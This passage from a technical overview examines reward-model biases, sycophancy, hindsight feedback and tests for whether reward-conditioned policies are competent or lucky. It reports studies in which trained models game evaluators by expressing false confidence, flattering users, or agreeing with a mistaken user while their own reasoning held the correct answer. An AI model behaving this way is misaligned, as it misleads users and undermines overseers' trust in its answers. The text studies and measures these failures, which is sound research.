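In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty had caused both changes. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to confident answers as well as long ones, so once length was penalized, expressing confidence was an easier way to get a high score.

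Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Existing models wrote the test answers, but the damage appears in the answers that a newly trained model will write. Among the 30 published corrections they surveyed, they found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

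They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward, or at least picking the highest-scoring of many answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from a pool of praise when praise for concision kept shortening the answers. An engineer who does this should check the same four things.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

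People who praise a flattering answer often do so because they don't yet know it is wrong. Feedback given later can correct this. In the earlier example, suppose half of the people who received the flattering answer discover the mistake and no longer praise it. Its praise rate falls from 90% to 45%, and conditioning on praise now gives the correct answer 70% of the time after one round and 78% after two. Delayed feedback favours the correct answer if more than 22% of those people discover the mistake.

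Liang and colleagues test this idea in a shopping study. They simulate consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and can harm people. A chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needed, and the evaluator judges the advice after seeing that result.

They trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, both from language models, and then tested the chatbots on people. Each chatbot served 100 participants, who rated it before and after learning how their purchase had turned out.

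| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

Before customers knew the results, they liked the two chatbots about equally. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that no available model had it. Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping, but the hindsight version also did better than the original model on separate tests of hallucination, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.44. Its sycophancy score improved slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better.

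The method works because the evaluator no longer has to predict the result. A chatbot can raise a prediction by exaggerating, but it cannot change a simulated result this way as long as the simulator does not receive its claims as input. The simulator can be imperfect, but if it consistently overestimates how good some product's results will be, the chatbot can still learn to recommend that product.

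Delayed feedback also reintroduces luck, because good advice sometimes turns out badly and the evaluator may then blame the adviser. This is usually a good trade, since averaging over many cases or several simulated results removes luck but would not have removed the exaggeration.

Some consequences never reach the evaluator. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable product would have lost no praise. Personal advice is even harder to evaluate. If a model tells a user that they needn't apologise to a friend, much of the harm falls on the friend, and the user may remain satisfied. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and a long horizon will need more elaborate simulations.

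### Whether capable models can work out what evaluators mean

Luo and colleagues are more optimistic. Evaluators can write down what was good and bad about an answer, and language models can already interpret such comments. A model trained on answers described as "friendly but wrong" and "blunt but correct" might produce one that is friendly and correct. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfing only in separate captions. Given enough varied feedback, a language model could learn what evaluators mean without anyone listing the biases to remove.

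Tayal and colleagues make the related point in their survey that language can convey intent and causal structure. A comment that one answer is better "because it addresses the edge case" gives the reason for the preference, which a score does not. They also cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model that, after training on people's preferences, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result shows how much a model can learn from preferences, but the models were also judged by people's preferences, so the comparison could not reveal features that people like but would not endorse.

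Crome offers better evidence for this view. A language model generated its list of qualities, and it still beat RRM, by 85.2% to 82.5%, when a weaker open model generated the list. Language models can evidently identify much of what evaluators value.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its reasoning contains the correct one. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of models that had given in to a mistaken user. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model and scenario, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed with the user and left the correction out.

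Conditioning on praise does nothing to discourage flattery. The better a model predicts praise, the more accurately it learns that flattery earns praise. In the two-answer example, predicting praise perfectly shifted the model towards the wrong answer. Greater ability does help if it makes the model more certain of the truth before training begins, because flattering answers then start out rare.

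More feedback of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues note that many different rewards can explain the same preferences, however large the sample. If the friendly answers in a log are always the correct ones, it is impossible to tell from any number of ratings which of the two qualities people wanted. It would become possible if people who know the facts also rated a few friendly wrong answers and blunt correct ones.

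The optimistic view is therefore most plausible when the feedback includes informed judgements and the user can condition on those judgements specifically, for example with "still satisfied after checking the answer" instead of "great answer". Luo and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because their evaluator always knew the answer and so was unlikely to be fooled by a flattering mistake.

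## Testing whether a trained policy is competent or was lucky

The calculations in earlier sections mostly assume ideal training, so judging a real policy requires running it. A few good episodes prove little because they may be lucky too. Four tests apply to any conditioned policy, and it makes sense to do them in the order below. Models trained on praise need three more tests.

### Plot the achieved return against the target

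One test is to run the policy many times at each of several target returns, chosen from across the range in the log, and plot its average return against the target. If the policy is consistent, the points lie on the diagonal. Paster and colleagues also draw a histogram of the log's returns along the same axis, which shows how much data there is for each target.

If luck causes the gap between target and average return, low targets usually produce averages above the target and high targets produce averages below it. In the gambling environment, targets of −15 and −6 give averages of −5 and −2.5, while targets of 1 and 5 give −0.17 and −5. This happens because the bad luck behind the low returns and the good luck behind the high ones don't carry over to new episodes. In a nearly deterministic environment, the gap is more likely to come from training error or a target that requires stitching.

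A flat line means the policy earns about the same return whatever the target. Comparing its action probabilities in the same state under a low target and a high one helps explain why. If the probabilities are the same, the target has no effect on the network's output. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that the Decision Transformer's architecture makes this possible. When the researchers combined the target and the state into one input, returns followed the target closely but fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the log. If the probabilities differ but the returns don't, the policy's choices have little influence on the return.

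Rawat's survey gives two possible explanations for a downturn at high targets. The target may lie outside the data, or the policy may be choosing actions for their best outcomes instead of their average ones. The histogram helps to separate these. In the gambling environment, a sixth of the log received a return of 5, so a lack of data can't explain why a target of 5 gives −5. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also reports a downturn for RvS on simulated robots, in a log where most trajectories had low returns. Chance plays little part in those simulators, so thin data is the better explanation. But Chen and colleagues sometimes got good results by asking for more than the best logged return, as in the Atari game Seaquest.

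Yang and Zhang reduce the plot to one number, the root mean square difference between target and achieved returns, using 30 episodes per target. This makes methods easy to compare but hides the shape of the plot. For example, suppose the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no return in the log exceeds 40. A policy that matches the target perfectly up to 40 and then levels off has an error of 27, while one that achieves 40 for every target has an error of 31.

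A small error doesn't prove competence either. In the gambling environment, the return-conditioned policy has an error of 7.3 over the four targets. Always taking the sure reward is the best policy, but its error is 9.0 because it never produces the losses needed to match the low targets.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) measures the absolute difference between each episode's return and the target, then averages it over episodes. This suits deterministic tasks, but when returns vary by chance, the error is above zero even for a policy whose average return matches the target. For example, if an action returns 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the target is 1, the average return is 1 but the average absolute error is 0.67.

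### Repeat the decisions with new random events

With a simulator, a tester can return to an important decision, fix the action, let the policy continue, and repeat this 100 times with new random events. The tester then does the same for the main alternative. In the casino example, 100 repeats of the wager would produce about five wins and an average near $50, compared with $105 for the voucher.

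For each run, the tester must redraw the facts hidden from the policy, keeping fixed only what the policy has observed. In the box game, this means drawing the prize's location again each time. If the prize stayed in the same place, a lucky guess would win all 100 times.

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) present *STORI*, a benchmark of modified Atari games that helps with choosing what to vary. Its categories include unreliable actions, random events, rules that change over time and missing information. They warn that a policy that copes with one category won't necessarily cope with another. In Breakout, random events such as a ball bouncing off a block without destroying it cut performance to 15% of its normal level.

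Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since even the best possible policy would score less. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) accounts for this by scaling average returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. On that scale, the return-conditioned policy in the two-armed bandit scores 0 because it does no better than choosing an arm at random, even though it nearly tripled the behaviour policy's success rate.

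Varying the amount of chance in an environment can also help show whether a policy is competent or was lucky. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes mazes with black holes that teleport the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) varied the number of black holes from zero to four and collected new training data for each version.

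Bae and colleagues tested HIQL, a method that estimates values, on logs made of short route fragments. It failed to reach the goals when the maze had no black holes, but succeeded about 33% of the time when it had them. A method that does better when the maze becomes more random is relying on chance. HIQL applies expectile regression to single transitions without first averaging over an action's possible outcomes, so a lucky teleport raises its value estimates. Their new method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), finds points where the logged futures diverge and plans around the risky ones. BGP still succeeded about 90% of the time with four black holes.

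### Check what the conditioning variable reveals

A conditioning variable that reflects luck helps predict chance events. One way to test for this is to train two dynamics models to predict the next state and reward, one from the history and action alone and the other from those plus the conditioning variable. If the second model has a lower loss on held-out trajectories, the variable contains information about chance events.

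In the gambling environment, a model without the variable has a loss of 0.69 on gambles and zero on the sure reward, for an average of 0.46. Adding the return lowers the average to zero. Adding the average return of the chosen action leaves it at 0.46, because that return is the same whether the gamble wins or loses.

A low average loss can hide a serious problem. In the casino, the average loss without the return is only 0.04, because most visitors take the voucher and most wagers lose. But without the return, the model gives each of the ten wins a probability of 5%, a loss of 3.0, and adding the return reduces that loss to zero. The tester should therefore also compare the losses with and without the return for the value that the policy will receive at run time.

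Paster and colleagues compared ESPER settings and found that agents whose clusters helped the dynamics model more got lower returns. This is some evidence that this check predicts performance, but it comes from one small environment, and the loss came from the same dynamics model that the clustering network had trained against. A new and larger model is a stricter test because the clustering network can't have learned to exploit its weaknesses.

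The new model must also represent uncertainty. ESPER's dynamics model predicts a bell curve of fixed width, so its predictions can't reflect a clue that the next result will be either very good or very bad. Barsainyan and colleagues found that two more elaborate models, the leading learned simulators DreamerV3 and STORM, also greatly underestimated how much outcomes vary. By their measure, the gap was between 1 and 2 in the ordinary game and above 300 with random events added.

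Passing this test doesn't rule out hidden information. The expert in the box game always wins, so the return adds nothing to what the action already predicts. The return therefore passes the test, but the trained policy wins only half its games.

### Measure how far the policy moved

Under exact success conditioning, the relative improvement from one decision equals the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies, so Russo proposes using this distance as a diagnostic. The engineer keeps some successful trajectories out of training and calculates the distance at every state in them. To do this, the engineer divides each action's squared change in probability by its old probability and adds up the results across actions.

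The estimate is the sum of these distances along each trajectory, averaged over trajectories. The calculation must use the probabilities of all actions at each state. Using only the action taken biases the estimate, because the actions that conditioning favours appear more often in successful trajectories than they would under β.

In the two-armed bandit with ε = 0.1, the good action's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The distance is 0.16 / 0.1 + 0.16 / 0.9 = 1.78, which matches the 178% rise in the success rate. When the distance is close to zero, conditioning has done almost nothing, and the team can learn this before running test episodes.

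The diagnostic measures improvement only in what the success label measures, so a large distance does not prove that the policy is better overall. In the casino, conditioning on leaving with $1,000 raises the probability of the wager from 0.2 to 1, which gives a distance of 0.64 / 0.8 + 0.64 / 0.2 = 4. The chance of leaving with $1,000 rises by 400%, from 1% to 5%, but the average amount taken home falls from $94 to $50.

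Training error also adds to the distance. Suppose a network trained on the 0.495/0.505 bandit chooses the worse arm 60% of the time. The distance is 0.04, which suggests a 4% improvement, but the success rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.499. We can detect some of these errors because exact conditioning can't multiply an action's probability by more than 1/V(s), so any larger increase must come from training error.

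If people produced the log, the engineer must first estimate β. A small error in a rare action's probability can greatly change the result, because β is in the denominator. Over several steps, the total is only a first-order estimate of the improvement, and Russo leaves open how useful that estimate is in large training runs.

### Three tests for a model trained on praise

Each of these tests compares the trained model with the model it started from, on questions neither saw in training. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

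The first test is to change the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator used in training praises 60% of the original model's answers and 85% of the trained model's, while a new evaluator praises 55% and 60%. The gain shrinks from 25 points to 5, so most of it depended on the first evaluator. Without the original model as a baseline, the trained model's drop from 85% to 60% could mean that the new evaluator is stricter. This test can't detect a bias that both evaluators share, such as favoring flattery.

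Next, hold the content fixed and change the style. An editor rewrites each model's answers in the other's style without altering any claims, and a second person checks that the claims are the same. Evaluators then rate all four versions:

| Praise rate | Original style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's content | 60% | 78% |
| Trained model's content | 64% | 82% |

In this example, the new style adds 18 points and the new content only 4. Some of the 18 may still be worth having, since a clearer layout can help the reader.

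The final test is to score the answers against an outcome that the evaluator didn't see, such as a hidden set of tests for a computer program, an answer key, or what happened to people who followed the advice. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, the results of customers' purchases showed which chatbot had given better advice, although their first ratings had not. The outcome must also stay out of later training, or the model may learn to raise that score too.

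### How many episodes to run

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

For rates of 60% and 80%, roughly those of return conditioning and ESPER in the game 2048, this gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.5, or 79 episodes per policy. A smaller difference, such as 60% versus 65%, requires about 1,470 episodes per policy.

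Rare wins also make testing harder. A gamble that wins 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of no wins in 100 episodes. It has a 26% chance of at least two, which would make it appear to have at least double its true win rate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one win takes 299 episodes. The same numbers apply to rare disasters, so a car that crashes on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips safely.

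Running more episodes gives a better estimate of one trained policy's success rate, but judging a training method also requires repeating the training, because results differ from run to run. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) follows the OGBench protocol of 6,000 evaluation episodes per task (8 training runs × 3 checkpoints × 5 goals × 50 test seeds). If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be at most 0.65 percentage points. But if the true success rates of different training runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, eight runs leave a standard error of about 1.8 points, however many episodes each run gets.

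Barsainyan and colleagues used three training runs and 100 evaluation episodes. In ordinary Breakout, they report scores of 60.7 ± 41.9 for DreamerV3 and 24.2 ± 3.6 for STORM. The runs vary so much that even this large difference could be due to chance.

### Scores that cannot settle the question

The best score from many runs is partly due to luck. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that all win 60% of the time and tests each on 25 episodes. The highest score will typically be about 78%, which makes that policy look like the better one in the sample-size example. The same thing happens when someone tries many target returns or checkpoints and reports the best. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes corrects for this. The OGBench protocol avoids the problem for checkpoints by averaging the scores of the last three.

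Judging a policy only by its best episodes is worse. A visitor who always wagers averages about $1,000 on their best 5% of nights, while one who always takes the voucher never leaves with more than $105. Like return conditioning, this measure favors the gamble because it selects the lucky episodes.

Deterministic benchmarks can't show whether a method handles luck well, because they involve almost none. In Paster and colleagues' tests, ESPER and the Decision Transformer had similar average scores on nine logs of simulated robots (64.2 and 62.7), although only ESPER solves the gambling task. Park and colleagues list four benchmarks common in earlier work on reaching goals from offline data, and none had random tasks.

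Bae and colleagues' results show how much this can conceal. In a large maze without teleporting, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goals 93% of the time with a planner called GAS, 91% with HIQL and 90% with BGP. In the maze with black holes, GAS fell to 39% and HIQL to 42%, while BGP stayed at 90%. The researchers reported BGP's best configuration, which favours it somewhat but is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points.

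### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Results above low targets and below high ones | Luck in the logged returns | Repeat key decisions with new random events |
| Flat line, same action probabilities at every target | The target doesn't affect the network's output | Join target and state into one input, retrain and plot again |
| Flat line, different action probabilities | The actions hardly affect the return | Compare the actions' average returns |
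| Downturn at targets common in the log | The policy gambles | Average all logged returns that followed the chosen action, including failures |
| Downturn only at rare or unseen targets | Too little data | Lower the target or collect more good trajectories |
| Conditioning variable improves a dynamics model | The variable reveals chance events | Remove that information or estimate values, then test again |
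| Variable passes, but the policy does much worse than the log | Hidden information | List what the people in the log could see |
| Policy barely moved | Low action-influence | Look for a sharper success criterion and check its alignment |
| Policy moved far without improving | Wrong success label or training error | Compare the label with average returns, then look for probabilities that grew too much |
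| Praise rose, but the unseen outcome did not improve | Style or the evaluator's quirks | Swap styles and change the evaluator |
| Score falls on new episodes | Selection of a lucky run | Report only the new episodes, with enough of them |
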